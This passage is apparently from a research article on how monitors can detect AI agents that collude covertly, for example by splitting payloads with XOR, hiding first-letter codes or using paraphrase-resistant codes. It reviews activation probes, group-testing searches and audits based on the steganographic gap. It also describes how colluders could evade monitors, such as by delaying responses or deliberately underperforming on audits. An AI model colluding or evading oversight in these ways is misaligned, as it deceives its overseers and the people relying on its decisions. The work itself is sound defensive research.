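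Rose and colleagues tested this approach on the NARCBench benchmark. In its main setting, four agents form a committee, and two of them agree in a private channel to steer the vote. The 50 scenarios cover fields such as medicine, finance and law. Rose and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish colluding from honest agents by their activations, then combined the four agents' scores in several ways. One method subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

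On new committee scenarios, detection reached an AUC of 1.00 for all four open-weight models tested, perfectly separating colluding from honest runs. Without retraining, the best method for each model also reached 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack game with a covert code, though the best method varied.

Detection was worse in six other settings, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. With Llama-3.1-70B and a threshold of one false alarm per hundred honest runs, the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs in those settings. At the same false-alarm rate, a method that measures the similarity between agents' activations caught every colluding run in the blackjack game.

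Mohsin and Rahman found a flaw in how these probes had been tested. Only the colluders had been told to collude, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. The NARCBench probe couldn't distinguish these refusers from colluders, with an AUC of 0.46. A re-implementation of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

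They then trained a stronger probe with refusers among the negative examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUC 1.00). But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again, the AUC fell to 0.61. In the same test on code reviews and on two other models, the AUC fell from about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80.

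Removing the instruction also gives the probe inputs unlike its training data, which could explain part of the drop. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because a different probe kept more of its accuracy after the same change, with its AUC falling from 0.93 to 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman trained that probe on agents that received identical prompts and decided for themselves whether to collude. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about the decision, but much less than the first results suggested.

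Timing also inflated some results. A rule that checked for votes for the colluders' preferred option reached an AUC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

Activations can still reveal colluders when their messages don't. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier from every agent's public position in each round, and it caught none of these attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The stronger activation probe caught 77% of them. Most of this advantage probably came from recognizing the secret instruction, but that is still useful to a monitor that can't read the agents' prompts.

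The probe also responded to a goal that appeared in no prompt. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies and gave it only honest instructions. The probe distinguished these agents from ones fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUC of 0.995, or 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target publicly. It may instead have detected some other trace of the training replies. Its threshold also didn't transfer, and it flagged 21% of runs with the honestly fine-tuned model and 28% with the original model.

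In the committee task, the scan from the five-agent example identified exactly the right agents without using their number as an input. However, it gave high scores to the agents that had received the instruction, so in practice it might flag an agent that had refused to take part.

It is less clear how well these probes would work when nobody has told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues recreated a published experiment in which agents approve each other's work without being able to check it properly. Three of their five methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.73. On the original episodes from that experiment, Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89.

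None of these experiments involved a payload split by XOR, so it is unknown whether the agents in a hidden triple would have unusual activations. If they did, a monitor could rank the 50 agents by an activation score, keep the top ten and test only their 120 triples. That would take about 480 rounds instead of 770, but it works only if all three colluders are in the top ten. The following estimates assume that scores are normally distributed with the same spread for every agent, and that the three colluders' scores are independent.

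| AUC for a single agent | Chance that all three are in the top ten |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 0.61 | 3% |
| 0.73 | 10% |
| 0.93 | 64% |
| 0.99 | 96% |

A probe with an AUC of 0.73 is clearly better than guessing, but using it to exclude groups would discard the hidden triple nine times out of ten. Unless the scores are extremely good, it is safer to use them to choose which groups to test more sensitively than to exclude groups.

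### Using information from outside the messages

A monitor might know which agents have the same operator, which have been in contact, which were active at the same time and which would gain from a particular outcome. It can use these facts to choose candidate groups before looking at any messages. This assumes that colluding agents are linked in a way the monitor has recorded. The shortlist is the same whether or not the signal is a pure XOR, but the monitor still needs a joint test to detect the signal.

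Conley and Decarolis (2016) did this for groups of firms in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*. They studied Italian public-works auctions in which the contract goes to the bid closest to a trimmed average of the bids. One firm can hardly move that average, but several firms that coordinate can shift it toward a bid of their own. They formed candidate groups from links between firms, such as common owners or managers, and compared these groups' entry and bidding with those of randomly assembled groups. The tests performed well on auctions where a court case had revealed which firms were coordinating.

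For example, suppose the 50 agents work in five teams of ten. Each team contains 120 triples, so testing only within teams leaves 600 to test. The threshold falls from 4.70 to 3.93, and the monitor needs about 570 rounds instead of 770. But it misses every group that spans more than one team, as 97% of all triples do. An agent that makes purchases and one that audits them might be in different teams and still have good reason to collude.

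Records of contact can shorten the list in a similar way. Rose and colleagues count agents as colluding only if they have communicated, directly or through others. Suppose each of the 50 agents has exchanged messages with six others. Then at most 750 triples include an agent that has been in contact with both of the others, and testing these triples takes about 580 rounds. The monitor will miss triples linked by longer chains, by an unmonitored channel or by a code agreed before the records begin.

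Linked agents are also more likely to resemble one another for honest reasons, such as a shared base model. A monitor should therefore compare them with groups that have the same kind of link and are probably honest, not with random groups.

### Weighted error budgets

Bonferroni's correction only requires the tests' false-alarm rates to add up to 5%, so a monitor can use the team structure to give likely groups a larger share and still test the rest. In the example, it could divide half of the 5% among the 600 triples within teams and the other half among the 19,000 that cross teams.

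| Share of the budget for triples within teams | Rounds to find a triple within a team | Rounds to find a triple across teams |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (the same for every triple) | 770 | 770 |
| 50% | 610 | 810 |
| 90% | 580 | 900 |
| 100% | 570 | not tested |

An even split gives the monitor most of the benefit of testing only within teams, and a triple that crosses teams takes only 40 extra rounds to find. The increase is small because halving a test's budget has the same effect as doubling the number of tests, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. On average, the even split needs fewer rounds than equal treatment if the chance that the colluders are on the same team is more than about one in five.

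The same approach works with activation scores. The monitor can reserve half of its budget for triples among the top ten agents and use the other half for everything else, instead of discarding the 40 lowest-ranked agents. It must set the shares before it looks at the parities, because the false-alarm rate will exceed 5% if it gives more of the budget to triples whose parities already look unusual.

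A monitor that checks after every round can divide its starting money unequally among the bets. If it puts half on triples within teams, it will find such a triple after about 500 rounds on average, and one that crosses teams after about 670. With equal shares, it takes about 640 rounds in both cases.

### Testing larger groups that overlap

A monitor that does not know which agents are likely to collude can test larger groups, chosen so that every small group falls inside at least one of them. Statisticians call such a collection a covering design. One of the tested groups will contain all the colluding agents as long as there are no more of them than the monitor planned for, even if their signal is a pure XOR.

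Covering every triple of 50 agents with groups of ten takes at least 165 groups. Any two agents must appear together with each of the other 48. Each group that contains both has eight other members, so the two must share at least six groups. Each agent belongs to 49 pairs, and each pair must appear in at least six groups, which makes at least 294 appearances. Each group that contains the agent accounts for nine of them, so the agent must be in at least 33 groups. Fifty agents in at least 33 groups each fill at least 1,650 places, which takes at least 165 groups of ten.

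Choosing the groups at random is easier but less efficient. A random group of ten contains a given triple with probability 120/19,600, or about 0.6%. With about 488 random groups, there is a 95% chance that at least one contains a given triple, but on average about 980 of the 19,600 triples are missed. To have a 95% chance of covering every triple, the monitor needs about 2,100 groups.

Covering designs save work only if testing a whole group takes less work than testing each of its triples separately. A group of ten contains 120 triples, so a monitor that checked every triple in each of the 165 groups would make 19,800 checks, more than the 19,600 needed to check each triple once.

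The parity of all ten bits won't detect the hidden triple, because the other seven bits are coin flips and the product averages zero. The monitor needs a score that responds to dependence in any part of the group. It could add up the squared parity averages of the 120 triples, or use dHSIC, which includes all 1,013 subsets of two or more agents if the features are bits. But only one term in each sum contains the signal, and the others add noise. The table gives rough figures for a parity bias of 0.2, assuming that 165 groups are enough.

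| Score | Number of tests | Rounds for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of each triple | 19,600 | 770 |
| Sum over the 120 triples in each group of ten | 165 | 2,000 |
| Sum over all 1,013 subsets in each group of ten | 165 | 5,200 |

The lower threshold for 165 tests doesn't nearly make up for the extra noise. A monitor that uses these sums also has to do more work after an alarm, because the alarm shows only that some dependence exists among ten agents.

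When the messages are bits, a monitor can save computing time without losing power by calculating the triples' parities together but still testing each one separately. Groups of eight work particularly well for 50 agents because a geometric structure called the inversive plane of order 7 gives 350 such groups that contain every triple exactly once. Within each group, the monitor counts how often each of the 256 possible patterns occurs. The fast Walsh–Hadamard transform then converts the counts into the parity averages of all subsets of the eight agents, using 2,048 additions and subtractions.

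For 770 rounds, this takes about 2,800 steps per group, compared with about 43,000 to calculate the group's 56 triple parities one at a time. The whole search takes about 1 million steps instead of 15 million. The faster search still tests 19,600 triples, so it needs the same 770 rounds. But both versions take well under a second for 50 agents, and the shortcut doesn't apply to features such as embeddings.

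Searching for larger hidden groups is still impractical. Among 1,000 agents, it takes at least 1.4 × 10¹⁸ groups of twenty to cover every possible group of ten. Testing them all would take 45 years at a billion tests per second, and no known test of twenty agents is both that fast and sensitive enough to detect a weak parity among ten.

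## Finding the group by changing messages

So far the monitor has only read messages. Some monitors can also change them, either before other agents see them or afterwards, by replaying a logged round with edited text. This can greatly shorten the search for a hidden group, because one experiment can rule out a large share of the possible groups.

Suppose three of 50 agents send a covert signal that makes a committee approve a payment more often, and all three messages are needed to convey the payload. The monitor rewords some agents' messages without changing their meaning and checks whether the committee still approves more often than usual. The effect persists only if the monitor left all three of the signaling messages unchanged.

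### Eighteen experiments instead of 19,600 tests

The monitor numbers the agents from 1 to 50 in any order and rewords only the messages of agents 26 to 50. If the effect persists, all three colluders are among the first 25 agents. If it disappears, at least one colluder is among the last 25. Either result halves the range that contains the highest-numbered colluder, and the monitor can keep halving it. The table shows the experiments if the colluders are agents 12, 27 and 41.

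| Agents whose messages stay as they are | Effect | Where the last colluder must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | disappears | 26 to 50 |
| 1 to 38 | disappears | 39 to 50 |
| 1 to 44 | persists | 39 to 44 |
| 1 to 41 | persists | 39 to 41 |
| 1 to 40 | disappears | 41 |

The monitor leaves agent 41's messages unchanged from now on and searches agents 1 to 40 in the same way. It finds agent 27 after six experiments and agent 12 after five more. Narrowing 50 agents down to one takes at most six halvings, so finding a triple takes at most 18 experiments. No sequence of yes-or-no experiments can guarantee finding it in fewer than 15, because 14 experiments have only 16,384 possible sets of answers and there are 19,600 triples.

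*Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (Angluin and Chen, 2006) gives a general version of this search that finds a group of k among n agents in about k · log₂ n experiments. The monitor doesn't need to know k, because after finding each member it checks whether the group is complete. It does this by rewording the messages of all agents except the members found so far, and it stops if the effect persists. For a group of ten among 1,000 agents, this takes at most 100 experiments and ten of these checks, instead of a search through 2.6 × 10²³ candidate groups.

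Each experiment has to run long enough to overcome noise, so using fewer experiments can still take more rounds. Suppose the committee approves the payment in 60% of rounds when the signal gets through and in 50% when it doesn't. To keep the chance of any wrong answer in 18 experiments below 5%, the monitor needs about 750 rounds per experiment, or 13,500 in total. If the signal raises approvals to 70%, the monitor needs about 180 rounds per experiment, or 3,200 in total. The passive search needed 770 rounds to find a triple with a parity bias of 0.2.

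For small groups, then, changing messages can take more data than reading them. The halving search needs about 106,000 rounds to find ten agents among 1,000 at the weaker effect. That is a lot, but it is feasible, and an exhaustive search of recorded messages is not. A monitor that replays logged rounds can also use the same 750 rounds for all 18 experiments, so it runs 13,500 replays instead of 13,500 new rounds.

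Counting approvals works only if the payload usually favours one decision. If it favours approval as often as rejection, the committee approves equally often with and without the signal. The monitor then has to replay each round with the original and the reworded messages and count how often the decision changes.

### Group testing

The same problem arises in medicine. According to *Group Testing* (2019), the field of group testing began in 1943, when Robert Dorfman pointed out that pooling samples could greatly reduce the number of tests needed to screen for syphilis. A pooled test is positive if at least one sample in the pool is positive.

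*Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025) proves that finding one hidden group is equivalent to group testing. Here, the agents whose messages the monitor rewords are the pooled samples, the colluders are the infected samples, and the test is positive if the effect disappears. Any method for finding k infected samples will therefore find k colluders in the same number of experiments.

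Some of these methods choose every pool in advance, which would let a monitor run all its experiments at once. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) reports that, for error-free tests and few infected samples, in the limit of a large population, designs fixed in advance need about as many tests as designs that use earlier results.

A monitor might also use fewer rounds by running shorter experiments and tolerating some wrong answers. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) shows that a noisy test can't provide more information than the equivalent noisy communication channel. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, that limit is 0.53 bits per experiment. Identifying one of 19,600 triples takes 14.3 bits, so the monitor needs at least 27 experiments, each taking about 160 rounds at the weaker effect. If some method comes close to the limit, the total would be about 4,300 rounds instead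 of 13,500.

### Several hidden groups

If there are several hidden groups, the effect persists whenever at least one whole group keeps its original messages. In Angluin and Chen's terms, the agents are the vertices of a hypergraph, a network whose links, called hyperedges, can join more than two vertices. Each hidden group is a hyperedge, and each experiment shows whether the agents that keep their original messages include at least one whole hyperedge.

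The halving search still finds one group. If no agent belongs to two groups, the monitor can then reword that group's messages in every later experiment and search again. In the earlier example of 16 separate triples among 50 agents, this takes at most 288 experiments, plus a check after each triple for any remaining effect. The halving search has to run its experiments one after another. Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang (2022), in *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs*, show how to run experiments in far fewer successive batches when groups don't overlap. They also prove that, as the number of agents grows, no fixed number of batches is enough unless the number of experiments becomes enormous.

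Overlapping groups are harder to find, because rewording one group's messages can also destroy another group's signal. Angluin and Chen prove that if all groups have the same size k, the number of experiments can still grow in proportion to the number of groups, but with an added factor of 2^(4k). For triples that factor is 4,096, so the guarantee is of little use for a population of 50 agents. *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (Pham and Ta, 2026) gives a method that finds m hidden triples among n agents with only on the order of m · log n experiments, all of them fixed in advance. But the method assumes that every triple is equally likely to be a hidden group, independently of the others, and colluding agents are unlikely to team up at random.

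Groups of different sizes can make the search impractical, because small groups can mask a large one. Suppose 20 agents form ten pairs, each with its own signal, and a group of ten contains one agent from every pair. If the monitor can't tell the signals' effects apart, it learns about the larger group only from experiments that change messages from at least one agent in every pair. Each such experiment can test only one of the 1,024 ways to choose one agent from every pair. Angluin and Chen cite a general lower bound based on a similar construction. A monitor that records a separate outcome for each signal avoids the problem.

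Redundancy also creates overlapping groups. If any three of five agents' messages are enough to convey the payload, there are ten hidden triples, and the halving search finds only one. Rewording the messages of all three members leaves two colluders, who can't convey anything by themselves, so the monitor may think it has found everyone. It should reword one member's message at a time and search again after each change.

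### When the answers can mislead

The search works only if changing the messages has an effect the monitor can measure. The monitor can check for one by rewording every message at once. If nothing changes, there is nothing to search for. According to Anwar and colleagues, the monitor must be able to intercept and replay the messages, see the response without letting it cause real harm, and observe the effect before it stops watching. A receiver can prevent the last of these by delaying its response. Rewording a message can still change what the receiver does even when the signal is perfectly hidden, as when the colluders use a fresh secret key in every round to defeat passive tests of messages and outcomes.

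Rewording also has to destroy the signal. Motwani and colleagues proved that paraphrasing can't remove information that agents convey by choosing what to say rather than how to say it. Codes in the wording can also survive. Denamganaï cites work by Mathew and colleagues in which one-bit codes, optimised to withstand paraphrasing, got through more than 90% of the time. Replacing messages with ones from an honest agent would remove both kinds of signal, but also the honest information in the original messages.

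Rewording can also change a decision by losing honest information. If three honest agents each supply a figure that the committee needs, and careless rewording garbles them, the search will identify those three agents as the hidden group. To guard against this, the monitor can give the same original and reworded messages to an agent that isn't colluding. If that agent's decision changes just as much, the effect probably comes from the honest content.

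Finally, the agents must not react to the experiment. Colluders who notice altered text might stop signalling for the whole round, no matter whose message was altered. The effect would then disappear in every experiment, and the halving search would return the last three agents on the list. Replaying logged rounds keeps the original senders from noticing, although the receiver's model still processes the edited text.

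Four more experiments can catch many of these mistakes. The effect should persist when the monitor rewords all messages except those of the three suspects, and disappear when it rewords only the messages of any one suspect. Repeating the search with the agents in a different order should also lead to the same three.

### Comparing a partner with an outsider

Denamganaï tested this kind of intervention in October 2026 on one speaker and one partner. In each simulated market, three sellers and three buyers traded for ten hours, and each seller could send the others one message an hour. In the markets with a covert code, the speaker used the first letter of its message to tell the partner whether to hold its price or lower it.

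The test, called Partner-Outsider Positive Listening, compares the partner with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has the partner's role and the public history but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes. For each of 40 sampled hours per condition, Denamganaï replayed the logged prompt to both agents with the speaker's original message and with a paraphrase, and collected five replies to each version. The replies fell into four categories: lower the price, hold it, raise it or withdraw the offer.

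The distance between the two sets of replies is half the sum of the differences in the four shares. If an agent lowers its price in four of five replies to the original and holds it in the fifth, but lowers it in only one of five replies to the paraphrase and holds it in the other four, the distance is ½ · (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. Even identical prompts produce somewhat different replies, so Denamganaï also collected a second set of replies to the original and subtracted the distance between the two sets of replies to the original. The test score is the partner's corrected distance minus the outsider's.

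Each of the five conditions had ten markets. The table divides the last condition by whether the speaker's stated intention agreed with the code. Its last column gives the results of the language model that monitored every seller's messages.

| Condition | Partner minus outsider (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the message monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
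| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and covert code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that disagree | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

The test clearly separated markets with a code from those without one. The message monitor flagged fewer markets with the code alone than markets with no collusion, because honest sellers talked openly about price floors. It never identified the colluding pair. The monitor that read only the speaker's messages missed even openly stated intentions.

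A score near zero would mean little if the outsider ignored the messages. When the speaker stated its intention, the outsider responded to the messages' meaning, but only by 0.05 (interval 0.003 to 0.10), which is fairly weak evidence that it was paying attention to them. The evidence that the partner responded is much stronger, because in an earlier comparison paraphrasing moved the partner by 0.62 and the outsider by 0.00.

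The experiment was an easy case for the test. Denamganaï told the partner which code to use, scripted the speaker's messages and chose a first-letter code because paraphrasing destroys it. The market used a single model, and the colluders didn't adapt to the test. Each replay edited only the latest message, so the test would miss a convention that earlier messages had established. The test could also miss a code that the model had learned in training, because the outsider was a copy of the partner's model and would understand it too. The test doesn't detect collusion through a joint reward alone, because there is no private code to disrupt.

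Denamganaï didn't try larger groups, so it is an inference that the test could find three or more senders. The monitor would reword different sets of messages and use the difference between partner and outsider as the effect in the halving search. A three-way parity would probably be harder to detect than the market code. If rewording makes one agent's bit random, the parity stays the same half the time, so the receiver's action changes in only half the rounds, and detecting the effect takes about four times as many rounds. Editing messages from several agents can also make a conversation incoherent, because later messages may respond to wording that was changed.

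### Who can use what a message contains

The measure that Anwar and colleagues proposed in February 2026, called the steganographic gap, also compares two agents, but it asks what they can do with a message and not how they react to a change in it. An auditor chooses a task and measures how much the message improves the performance of the suspected receiver and of a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code:

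gap = (receiver's score with the message − without it) − (sentinel's score with the message − without it).

In one experiment, a model had to track a series of coin flips. Anwar and colleagues trained it to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails in its reasoning. Reading this reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points, and one that had learned no codewords gained about 4. The gap between the model's gain and the sentinel's was therefore about 15 points for the partly informed sentinel and 48 for the uninformed one.

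The result depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues used a simple cipher that scrambled letters but left digits unchanged. When the task was to answer questions using the reasoning, the gap stayed near zero because the useful numbers were still readable. When the task was to spot remarks about being in an evaluation, the gap rose sharply. An auditor who chooses the wrong task can miss a payload, so Anwar and colleagues recommend using several tasks based on specific threats.

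Denamganaï's test avoids this choice by observing the partner in its own task. It detects a code only if the partner acts on it, whereas the steganographic gap could reveal information that the partner could use but doesn't. But the gap can be wrong, because a receiver that recognises the audit might deliberately do badly, and a less capable sentinel can create a gap where there is no code. Comparing several sentinels helps with both problems, because the receiver would have to guess how well each one performs.

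An auditor could also use the gap as the effect to measure when searching for a hidden group. The auditor would show the receiver and the sentinel only some agents' messages and check whether the receiver still had an advantage. If the colluders split the payload by XOR, the receiver would have an advantage only when all their messages were present. This too is an inference, since Anwar and colleagues tested their measure only on single models that read their own reasoning.
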